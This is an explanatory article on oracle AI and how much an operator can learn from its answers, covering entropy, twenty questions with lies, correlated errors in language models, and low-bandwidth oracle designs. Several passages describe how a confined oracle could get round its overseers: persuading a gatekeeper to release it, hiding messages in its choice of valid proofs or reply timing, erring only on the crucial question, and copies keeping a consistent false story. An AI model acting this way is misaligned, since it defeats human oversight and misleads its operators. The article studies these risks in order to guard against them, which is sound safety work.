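# Oracles that answer questions and how much a person can learn from them

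## What an oracle is and how its answers are measured

In AI alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, with no robot arms, money or internet connection. It can affect the world only through what its operator reads, the operator being the person who asks the questions and acts on the answers. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much the operator can learn from it. This may be only a small part of the information the oracle has, because the answers may be few or very short, the operator may need a long time to absorb them, and there may be good reason not to trust them.

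The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on the forum LessWrong attributes the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the main academic treatment of the idea. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and that people can reach only through text messages.

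Bostrom returned to oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he compared them with two other designs, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, describes a genie as a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. The three designs differ less than one might expect in what they could eventually bring about, because an operator can ask an oracle for the blueprint of whatever a genie would have built, and then build it. They do differ in how people can keep control of them. Narrow oracles are not new, since a pocket calculator is one for arithmetic.

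Researchers still use the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path than autonomous agents, cites the 2012 paper. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues model an AI adviser as an oracle in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026).

### Why a system that only answers looked safer

The case for oracles begins with their lack of physical means to escape. An AI with access to a factory might find many physical ways out of its confinement. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts closing those off as a real achievement, even though an oracle would still have one route left, persuading someone to help it.

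The same paper argues that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to hold their own values, so a system that one group thought safe would alarm another. All of them could accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. This requirement takes much less description than a whole set of human values, so the paper infers that a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to achieve. It adds that readers need not take the estimate too literally, and they probably shouldn't, because a system with a short description can still be hard to build and "answers accurately" would itself need a lot of explanation.

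The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made roughly this point in *Dreams of Friendliness*. A system that answers hard questions has to decide what to find out, how to sift it, and which of all possible responses to give. This is already goal-directed work, though people who propose an oracle often suppose that it would need no goals because it would just answer. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything, but earlier goals led them to buy the watch and learn to read it. If Yudkowsky is right, an oracle can have the wrong goals just as a genie can, and they would show up in its answers.

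Yudkowsky also tested the box with people. He played a confined AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who would earn $10 for keeping him in. He talked his way out in three of five games. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence about how a careful laboratory would behave, but an AI might be more persuasive than a human. An oracle that works exactly as its designers intended can still do harm if its operator uses it badly, which is one reason Bostrom does not treat the safety ranking of the three designs as obvious.

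*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* nevertheless holds that an oracle is strictly safer than an AI at large. The remaining danger comes through the oracle's answers, as does all of the benefit. One precaution the paper recommends is to restrict those answers, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". To measure how much less the operator can learn under such a limit, we need a unit of information.

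### Bits, entropy and mutual information

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and sets aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. When the possible messages are equally likely, the natural measure of a message's information is the logarithm of the number of possible messages, and if the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit. The result of a fair coin toss has two possibilities, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

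Suppose a plant has eight pumps, exactly one is faulty, and the operator has no idea which. Learning which pump is faulty gives the operator log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Three yes-or-no answers could also identify the pump, since each can halve the candidates, from eight to four to two to one.

Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and entropy extends the measure to cover that. For an unknown thing X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

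H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values. Entropy is the operator's average uncertainty in bits. Shannon gives the example of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, against 2 bits for four equally likely letters. An operator can see where the saving comes from by asking about the likeliest letter first, then the next likeliest, then one of the remaining pair. Half the time one question is enough, a quarter of the time it takes two, and otherwise three, which makes 1.75 on average.

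If the operator is already 99% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the question's entropy is only 0.08 bits. A "no" would provide 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred times, and the usual "yes" provides almost no information. If the operator is completely and correctly certain, the entropy is zero and the answer provides no information.

So far the answers have all been right. To allow for errors one needs mutual information, the number of bits that an answer removes, on average, from the operator's uncertainty:

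I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here Y is the answer and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the operator has seen Y. If a question has two equally likely answers and the oracle errs at random once in a hundred times, each answer gives the operator 0.92 bits by Shannon's calculation. This is less than the 0.99 bits one might first guess, because the operator does not know which answers are wrong. The figure drops to 0.53 bits if the oracle errs one time in ten, and to zero if it errs half the time, because the operator could then do as well by flipping a coin.

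These figures assume that errors occur at random. An oracle that could choose when to err might answer every trivial question correctly and give its one wrong answer to the most important question. A low error rate on easy questions would then be weak evidence that the answer the operator most needs is correct.

### Where information is lost

An operator may learn less than they need to know because information can be lost in the question, in the channel that carries the answer, or in the reader's understanding of it.

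The question limits what an operator can learn, however much the oracle knows. Asking whether the fault lies in pumps 1 to 4 can give the operator only one of the three bits needed to identify the faulty pump. Asking which pump is the oldest may reveal nothing about the fault. If the fault is in the power supply, even an accurate answer about which pump to replace will be useless.

The channel is whatever carries the answer out, and its bandwidth is the number of bits it can carry per answer or per unit of time. If the oracle can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so one reply cannot identify the faulty pump among more than three. If it can report a probability to three figures, it has about a thousand possible replies, and each carries at most roughly 10 bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a tradeoff: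 more possible replies leave more room for a hidden or manipulative message, but they also reduce the number of follow-up questions, each of which would give the oracle another chance to send one. A low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list written in advance, which limits what each reply can carry but may require more questions.

A person also has to read the answer, and an engineer with five minutes to spare may learn nothing from a 400-page analysis of the pumps. *Superintelligence 15* describes a harder case, in which an AI previews the future that its plan would bring about. That future is far too large to fit in a human brain or a short conversation, so the AI has to leave out nearly all of it. The operator will notice a ruinous detail only if the AI includes it, and the AI will include it only if it predicts that the operator might object. When a reader can't take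 in everything, whoever writes the summary therefore makes much of the decision.

A good link in this chain cannot make up for a bad one. Write X for what matters, A for the correct answer to the question the operator asked, Y for the reply that comes out, and Z for what the operator concludes from it. If each of these depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, then

I(X;Z) ≤ the smallest of I(X;A), I(A;Y) and I(Y;Z).

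By the data-processing inequality, what an operator can learn from an oracle is limited by both the relevance of the question and the time available to read the answer. More bandwidth doesn't help if the question misses the point.

### Length, learning and freedom of choice

Length is the easiest property of an answer to measure, but it is a poor guide to any other. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. This means that the structure of the language determines about half of what a person writes. Encoding a thousand characters one by one, using 26 letters and a space, takes about 4,750 bits, but the writer freely chooses only about half of that. Even that half may contain nothing the operator did not already know.

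Mutual information measures how much the operator learns from an answer. It can never exceed the answer's length, and it can be zero however long the answer is.

Another measure is the oracle's freedom of choice. If the operator would accept any of N answers, the oracle has log₂ N bits of freedom. This is the measure to worry about when the oracle may not be trustworthy, because it could pursue a purpose of its own through its choice among acceptable answers. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) gives the example of a mathematical proof. A program can check that the proof is valid, but a theorem has many valid proofs, and a hostile and very clever author might pick one whose text also encodes a threat. A commenter under the post described the aim as removing "all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

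| Answer | Length | What the operator learns | Freedom of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", to a question whose answer the operator already knew | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" or "no", evenly balanced, with no way to check | 1 bit | up to 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1,000 characters of advice, with no way to check | about 4,750 bits | anything from 0 to about 2,400 bits | about 2,400 bits |
| The two prime factors of a 600-digit number | about 2,000 bits | just under 1,000 bits | 0 |

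In the last row, the operator has a 600-digit number, knows that it is the product of two 300-digit primes, and asks for the primes with the smaller one first. The reply is 600 digits long, or about 2,000 bits. Either prime gives the other by division, so the operator learns only as much as one prime would tell them, which is just under 1,000 bits if they began with no idea which prime it was. A program can check the reply by testing that both numbers are prime and multiplying them. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so exactly one reply will pass, and the oracle has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of freedom even though its answer is long and informative.

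The operator still has to close small leaks one at a time. Without the instruction to put the smaller prime first, the oracle could convey one bit through the order of the two primes. It could also convey information by varying how long it takes to reply. Christiano's remedy, devised for a filter that reports only success or failure, is to accept messages during the first ten minutes and always release the result after exactly ten. The oracle can still choose whether to answer at all. Christiano hoped to control this choice with rewards and punishments, but later conceded that the incentive scheme fails. His point about spare degrees of freedom does not depend on that scheme, and forcing a unique answer also works for much longer problems than factoring.

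Strictly by Shannon's definitions, though, the operator in this example learns nothing, because the 600-digit number determines its own factors and their entropy given the number is therefore zero. Shannon noted the same problem with the digits of π. A machine that computes them produces a definite sequence, so in principle nobody needs to transmit them, since the recipient could build a second machine. He allowed that this might be impractical, and that one may then choose to treat the digits as random. The same approach works for the factors, because an operator who cannot compute them is uncertain about them in every sense that matters for deciding what to do.

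*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds a theory on this gap. The paper objects that Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Its own measure, epiplexity, is meant to capture what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. Under this theory, computation can create information. Measuring what people learn from an oracle requires some such adjustment for many of the questions they would want to ask. The axioms already settle whether a statement has a proof, and the rules of chess already settle the best move in a given position, so the answers would carry zero bits for an unlimited reasoner. Any figure for how much an answer teaches therefore applies only to an operator with particular knowledge and computing power.

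### What an answer is worth

None of these quantities gives the benefit of an answer, because none of them refers to anything the operator might do with it. Decision theory has a separate measure for that. Let a stand for an action open to the operator, and u(a, X) for how good the outcome of that action is when the truth is X. The value of the information in an answer Y is

V = E_Y[ max_a E[u(a, X) | Y] ] − max_a E[u(a, X)].

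The first term is the expected result of hearing the answer and then taking the best action, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected result of the best action chosen without the answer. In *Expected value of information*, Tomasik (2007) warns against the looser definition, which is the change in expected value from before to after learning something. A medical test that reveals a disease makes the patient's prospects look worse, but it may be well worth having because it changes the treatment. The formula accounts for this by averaging over good and bad news before anyone has heard either.

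For a single operator who interprets the answer correctly, V is never negative, since the operator can always ignore the answer. It is zero whenever the same action would remain best after every possible answer. The value of information is therefore not proportional to bits. A single bit that settles a high-stakes choice can be worth far more than the thousand bits in a prime factor that the operator has no use for. *Information Systems in Management Science* reports a 1979 example in which Andrew Vazsonyi showed that the value of information need not follow the amount of uncertainty it removes. The article also cautions that the definition, though straightforward, is extremely difficult to apply to real situations.

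The value of a bit can depend on who else hears it. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two rivals each choose one place to search. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If they choose the same place, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each can expect 1/2. If an oracle tells one player where the treasure is, that player always goes to the right place, meets the rival there half the time and has the treasure alone the other half, for an average of 3/4. The one-bit answer is therefore worth 1/4. If the oracle tells both players, they both go to the right place and get 1/2 each, so the same bit is worth nothing to either. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game with four equally likely states, where the whole truth amounts to two bits, in which an oracle helps one of the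 players most by revealing only part of it.

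## Twenty questions, with and without lies

The simplest oracle is the answering player in the game of twenty questions. That player thinks of something, and the other tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. The questioner is like an operator whose channel carries one bit at a time. The game is simple enough that we can calculate how many questions an operator needs, and how many more are needed when some of the answers are false.

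### Halving the possibilities

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences. The operator can tell two items apart only if they lead to different sequences, so twenty questions can single out one item from at most about a million. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, state the general rule that an operator with Q questions can always find the item if and only if there are at most 2^Q items.

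To get this far, each question has to split the remaining candidates in half. Binary search does this for a number between one and a million by starting with "Is it greater than 500,000?" and halving what is left with each later question. A lopsided question usually gets the likelier answer, which rules out very little. With a million candidates, "Is it 417?" provides about 0.00002 bits, and an operator who asked only such questions would need about half a million of them on average. Smaller imbalances add far fewer questions. If every question splits the candidates one-third to two-thirds, it provides 0.92 bits, and the operator needs about 22 questions on average and 35 at worst. If the splits are always one-tenth to nine-tenths, the average rises to about 43 and the worst case to 132.

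The operator should ask questions that halve the probability, not necessarily the number of items. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the item is a cat, and the other 50% is spread evenly over a million things. "Is it a cat?" is then a perfect first question. Half the time the game ends there, and otherwise it takes twenty more questions, so the average is 11 questions.

The cat example also shows when it helps to choose each question after hearing the last answer. If a million numbers are equally likely, a fixed list does just as well. The operator writes every number with twenty binary digits and asks whether the first digit is a 1, whether the second is, and so on. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the operator could hand over all twenty at once. With the cat, a fixed list still needs twenty questions to be sure of the answer, while an operator who can stop early needs 11 on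 average. Fixed lists also do badly in ordinary language, because people and animals have no agreed binary numbers. "Was this person born in the nineteenth century?" is a reasonable question, but useless if the oracle has just said that the person was born in the twentieth.

### Letting language models choose the questions

Outside mathematics, even someone who knows the item may be unsure of the answer. Expected information gain allows for this. If X is the hidden item and Y is the answer, the gain from a question is

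EIG = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

This is mutual information again, calculated from the side of the answer. H(Y) is the operator's uncertainty about the answer, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the operator already knew the item. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game about famous people. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which drops to 0.17 once one knows who the person is, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who the person is hardly reduces that uncertainty, so the question is worth only 0.01 bits. A rule based only on how evenly balanced the answers are would rate the two questions about equally.

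Choudhury and colleagues tested the method by having large language models play twenty questions. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, and the model asking the questions did not see these lists. A separate copy of the model, or a different model, gave the answers. At each turn, the questioning model listed candidates, discarded any that conflicted with earlier answers and proposed several questions. The program then asked the question with the highest estimated gain.

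OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 45% of the animals when the researchers simply prompted it to ask informative questions, 83% when it chose whichever question split its candidates most evenly, and 93% when it used expected information gain. For celebrities, the three figures were 45%, 63% and 86%. Across all the set-ups, the full method beat simple prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points. Each success rate comes from only 100 games and has a standard error of up to 5 points. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better with simple prompting.

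The discarding step was essential because the models often proposed candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out, and did so more as the game went on. When the researchers kept the calculation of information gain but removed the discarding step, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell to 25%, well below its rate with simple prompting.

### An oracle that may lie once

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam posed a harder version of the game in his 1976 autobiography. As quoted in *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014), someone thinks of a number between one and a million, and Ulam asks how many questions are needed to find it if that person could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had independently proposed a similar game in 1961, and mathematicians now call the game with lies the Rényi–Ulam game.

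Suppose the oracle may lie at most once in q questions, and the operator does not know when or whether it will. For any one item, there are then q + 1 possible sequences of answers: one with no lie, and one for each of the q places where the lie could come. No sequence can belong to two items, because an operator who received it could not tell which was right. So N items need N(q + 1) different sequences, and only 2^q exist:

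N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

The argument also covers an operator who chooses each question after hearing the last answer. For a given item, suppose the lie comes at question 5 in one game and question 9 in another. The two games are identical until question 5 gets different answers, so the sequences of answers still differ.

With 24 questions, the limit is 2²⁴/25, or about 671,000 items, which is too few. With 25 it is about 1,290,000. A million items therefore need at least 25 questions, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof that 25 are enough. (Andrzej Pelc had settled the question for every N in 1987.)

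The operator first asks for all twenty binary digits. If every answer was true, the answers spell out the number. If one was a lie, the number is one of the twenty that differ from this in a single digit. That leaves 21 candidates and five questions. If the candidate that fits all twenty answers is correct, the oracle can still lie once, so this candidate has six possible continuations: no lie, or a lie at any of the five remaining questions. Each of the other candidates has only one, because the oracle would already have used its lie. The total is 26, which is within the 32 sequences that five answers can form.

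The operator now asks whether the number is in a group of twelve, the leading candidate and eleven of the others. "No" leaves ten candidates. If any of them is the number, the lie has already been told, so four ordinary halving questions are enough to find it. "Yes" leaves the leading candidate, which now accounts for five possible sequences of answers, and the eleven others, which account for one each. The total is 16, exactly the number of sequences that four answers can form, and the operator continues in the same way with smaller groups.

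Allowing for one lie takes only five extra questions, for a total of 25. Asking every question twice, and a third time to settle the first disagreement, takes up to 41. The better strategy needs fewer because it treats the lie as one more thing to find out. There are 26 possibilities for which of the 25 answers was false, if any, so finding out takes 4.7 bits. Finding the number takes another 19.9 bits, and the sum is just under the 25 bits that 25 yes-or-no answers can provide.

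The inequality gives a lower limit that an operator can't always reach. For three items it would allow four questions, but Pelc's exact result is five. With up to k lies, the number of ways to place them among q questions replaces q + 1. With two lies, the minimum for a million items rises to 29 questions. In *LIAR!*, Spencer (2003) invites his audience to try 100 items with ten questions and one lie. The oracle wins this game because 100 × 11 is more than 2¹⁰.

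A well-designed fixed list of questions can also cope with a lie. The mathematics website Theorem of the Day gives a perfect list of seven questions for 16 numbers and one lie, where the two sides of the inequality are equal, since 16 × 8 = 2⁷. The operator can build such a list by asking for the four binary digits and then asking three questions about combinations of them, such as whether an odd number of the first, second and fourth digits are 1s. Each of the seven possible lies causes a different pattern of mismatches, so the operator can tell which answer to reverse. This is an error-correcting code, the same method that protects data on a disk.

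In long games, asking questions in two batches works almost as well as asking them one at a time. Dumitriu and Spencer (2005), in *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, showed that if the operator reads the first batch of answers before asking the second batch of questions, the loss becomes negligible as the game gets longer. This would matter to an operator whose oracle takes a week to reply.

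### How large a share of lies an operator can survive

An oracle that answers thousands of questions is unlikely to stop at one or two false answers. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, therefore capped the share of lies instead of the number, and asked when an operator could still be certain of finding the item. The answer depends on the rules:

| Rule | Share of lies at which the operator can no longer be certain |
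|---|---|
| The oracle sees the whole list of questions before it answers any | more than 1/4 |
| The oracle answers one question at a time, and the cap applies to the final total | 1/3 or more |
| The oracle answers one question at a time, and may not exceed the cap at any point in the game | 1/2 or more |

Asking more questions helps only below these thresholds. There, the number needed grows with just the logarithm of the number of items, as it does without lies, though by a larger factor.

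An oracle that may lie in a third of its answers can prevent the operator from identifying the item, even though most of its answers are true. Suppose three candidates remain, and the oracle never settles on an item but only keeps more than one possible. Any useful question separates one candidate from the other two, and the oracle can always give the answer that fits the two, so each answer counts as a lie against only one candidate. Once a candidate has exceeded its allowance of a third of the questions, it drops out, and the oracle spreads the remaining lies over the last two so that, apart from rounding, neither exceeds its own third. The operator ends the game unable to choose between those two.

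For a fixed list of questions, the reason is different. If a share r of the answers may be false, the correct answers for any two items must differ on more than a share 2r of the questions. Otherwise the oracle could give a sequence of answers halfway between them, which would fit both items. But when there are many items, their correct answers can't all differ from one another on much more than half the questions. This gives 2r < 1/2, or r < 1/4.

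These results assume that the operator may ask any yes-or-no question. Dhagat and colleagues found that an operator who submits a fixed list of questions about single binary digits can handle only about 2^(1/(2r)) items, where r is the fraction of answers that may be lies, however often the list repeats the questions. If a tenth of the answers may be lies, the limit is about 32 items. The oracle can tell the truth about every digit but one and use all its lies on the remaining one. Questions that combine several digits remove this weakness, because a false digit would conflict with other answers in the list.

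### Random errors

Most machines that give wrong answers do so without a strategy, so a gentler version of the game lets the errors fall at random. *On an enhancement of RNA probing data using Information Theory* (2019) uses such a version to interpret laboratory data, with separate error rates for questions whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no". If both rates equal e, a well-balanced question carries at most

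C = 1 − H(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, which is the capacity of a noisy yes-or-no channel. For e = 10% this is the 0.53 bits mentioned earlier, so twenty bits need 20/0.53, or about 38 questions.

To get close to this, the operator keeps a probability for every item. After each answer, the operator multiplies the probability of each item that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and that of every other item by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The next question asks about a group of items that holds half the total probability. A false answer lowers the right item's probability without eliminating it, and later answers can raise it again. The figure of 38 is still an ideal, because Shannon's theorem guarantees near-certainty at this rate only for long messages. An operator who wants to be very sure of a single item needs more questions.

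Asking each question three times and taking the majority is easier. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. At a 10% error rate this is 2.8%. That sounds good for a single question, but the operator needs all twenty digits to be right:

| Method, with 10% random errors | Questions | Chance that all twenty digits are right |
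|---|---|---|
| Ask for each digit once | 20 | 12% |
| Ask for each digit three times | 60 | 57% |
| Ask for each digit five times | 100 | 84% |
| Ideal coding | about 38 per item | close to 100%, over a long series of items |

Repetition is wasteful because it asks as many questions about digits that are already clear as about doubtful ones. It also depends on an assumption that isn't shown in the table, which is that errors in the second and third answers are independent of errors in the first.

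### Whether language models err independently

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an operator can ask one the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. This reduces random errors but not errors the model makes every time. Suppose two models each score 90% on a test that asks each yes-or-no question once. The first has an independent 10% chance of error each time it answers, so taking the majority of three answers cuts its error rate to 2.8%. The second is always right about nine-tenths of the questions and always wrong about the rest, so repeating the questions doesn't improve its accuracy.

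Real models fall between the two. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's likeliest answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. In a mathematics test that *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) analyses, a model produced the right answer at least once on 6.6% of the problems, but a more frequent wrong answer won the vote. Google's Gemini scored 78.5 in a single attempt at a set of questions about videos, and 77.4 when *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) took the majority of three runs. The difference of about one point may be chance, but three runs should have improved the score, and they didn't because the model misread the same scenes in the same way each time.

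Letting a model reason at length before it answers seems to make its wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The practical harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a vote among the sampled answers could make any difference.

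Asking models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Yes-or-no questions are worse because they have only one wrong answer, so two models that both err must agree.

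Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. He had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between the errors of k models is φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and by this formula no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the sentences. The correct label in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

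That correlation would undo most of the benefit of a majority of three. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models voters whose chance of being right varies together from question to question. With a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.39, the majority in this model errs about 8% of the time, far closer to the 10% for a single voter than to the 2.8% for three independent ones. The correlation was much higher in the paper's own data. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. Their three votes were worth the same as 1.03 independent votes.

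Other tests gave similar results. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. No vote among them can score more than 94.8% on that test, because it can only choose among answers that the models give. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, and newer models may have solved some of them since June. Chen also found that, among models of similar quality, a varied group did better than a uniform one.

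In forecasting, the correlation looks even larger, but part of it comes from how researchers measure it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions about world events, and their errors correlated at 0.77. For human forecasters, he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would therefore have identical errors. Some of the 0.77 must reflect unpredictable outcomes like these.

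### What differently worded and linked questions add

If repeating a question mostly repeats the mistake, an operator can reword it or ask other questions that are logically linked to it. Rewording can reveal an error caused by a particular phrase, but a model that has the facts wrong will probably get them wrong in any wording. Linked questions can reveal more, because some combinations of answers cannot all be true. If an oracle gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, the operator knows before the election that at least one number is wrong.

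Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks of this sort in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's contradictory odds, and counted it as a failure if it was at least as bad as the 50% and 60% example. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite, 56% of those that only reworded the question, and 27% of those in which one event implied another.

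Consistency also gave some indication of accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, for which lower is better. Across the forecasters tested, violations of a check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the market questions. Other checks were much less informative, and on questions drawn from news articles the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36, so more consistent forecasters did slightly worse. These correlations come from a small number of forecasters. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

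Newer models have improved but still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, access to a search engine and asked it about real events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 20 points above or below 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models did very well on two simpler measures of consistency, which compared the possible outcomes of a single event. Models may be more consistent when the connection is easy to see, which is a reason to ask linked questions separately.

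Yuan and colleagues also compared linked questions with repetition. For each original question, they generated its opposite, a set of alternatives, and stricter and looser versions, and had GPT-5.1 answer each one separately and give its reasons. A smaller model trained on past events then read the whole set and revised the forecasts. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, whereas averaging ten answers to the original question improved it by 6.6%. But when the smaller model saw only the probabilities and not the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%. If two probabilities contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the reasons help to decide which to change. An operator whose oracle can send only numbers might therefore do better to repeat the question.

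Contradictions also reveal only some errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims, and gave a formula for how often both accept a false one:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10%, two independent models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that the researchers found within model families by one method, it happens 4.2% of the time. With 0.26, their average across families, it still happens 3.3% of the time. In their data, pairing models from different families made no consistent difference to the rate of shared errors.

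Gorbett and colleagues looked for such errors without an answer key by asking models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must have made a mistake, and if two models both do so, they share it. But if a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent but wrong, and checking for contradictions can't detect the error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the checks caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data. Such checks will find fewer of a model's errors if the model is better at keeping its answers consistent.

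Copies of an oracle that share an aim are a harder problem than copies that share a mistake. If ten copies all have some reason to make the operator replace the wrong pump, they will all give the same false answer, and a vote will have no random variation to remove. Spencer and Winkler's thresholds don't apply here, because they assume a limit on the share of lies and these copies have none. The copies might also all withhold the same answer. Even splitting an answer between two oracles, so that neither composes all of it, may not help if both have the same aim.

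Linked questions at least make the deception harder. If pump 3 is faulty and the oracle blames pump 5, it also has to give false answers about pressure, temperature and past repairs. Copies that can't see one another's questions have to invent the same story separately. A capable system might manage this, because its copies are likely to reason in the same way. The operator would then have a long, consistent and false account of the plant. Some of the linked questions should therefore have answers that the operator can check by reading a gauge at the pump.

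## The low-bandwidth oracle and the 2019 contest for questions to ask it

Repeated and linked questions give limited protection against an oracle with its own aim, because it can keep its false answers consistent. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead proposes limiting either the answers the oracle can give or the occasions on which an answer can earn it a reward.

### Taking the dangerous answer off the list

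Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle, because nobody knows how persuasive a future AI might be and a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. In their model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and always acts to get as much reward as it can. At least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and release brings a higher reward than anything else. An oracle that can give any answer will find this one and give it. The operator can either make the dangerous answer unavailable or arrange that the oracle gains nothing by giving it.

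The low-bandwidth oracle is designed to prevent dangerous messages by limiting what the oracle can say. The operator writes a list of m answers and the oracle must choose one, so its reply carries at most log₂ m bits. If a hand-written list would be too restrictive, the operator can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow every shorter message. Either way, the design's safety depends on how well the operator judges which messages are dangerous.

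A list of companies could go with many questions, such as which will grow fastest or which will go bankrupt. The reward determines which question the oracle is answering. To find out which share will perform best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company the oracle names, |L| is the number of companies on the list, and r(o) is the company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns the oracle 1, the worst earns it 0, and the others are evenly spaced in between.

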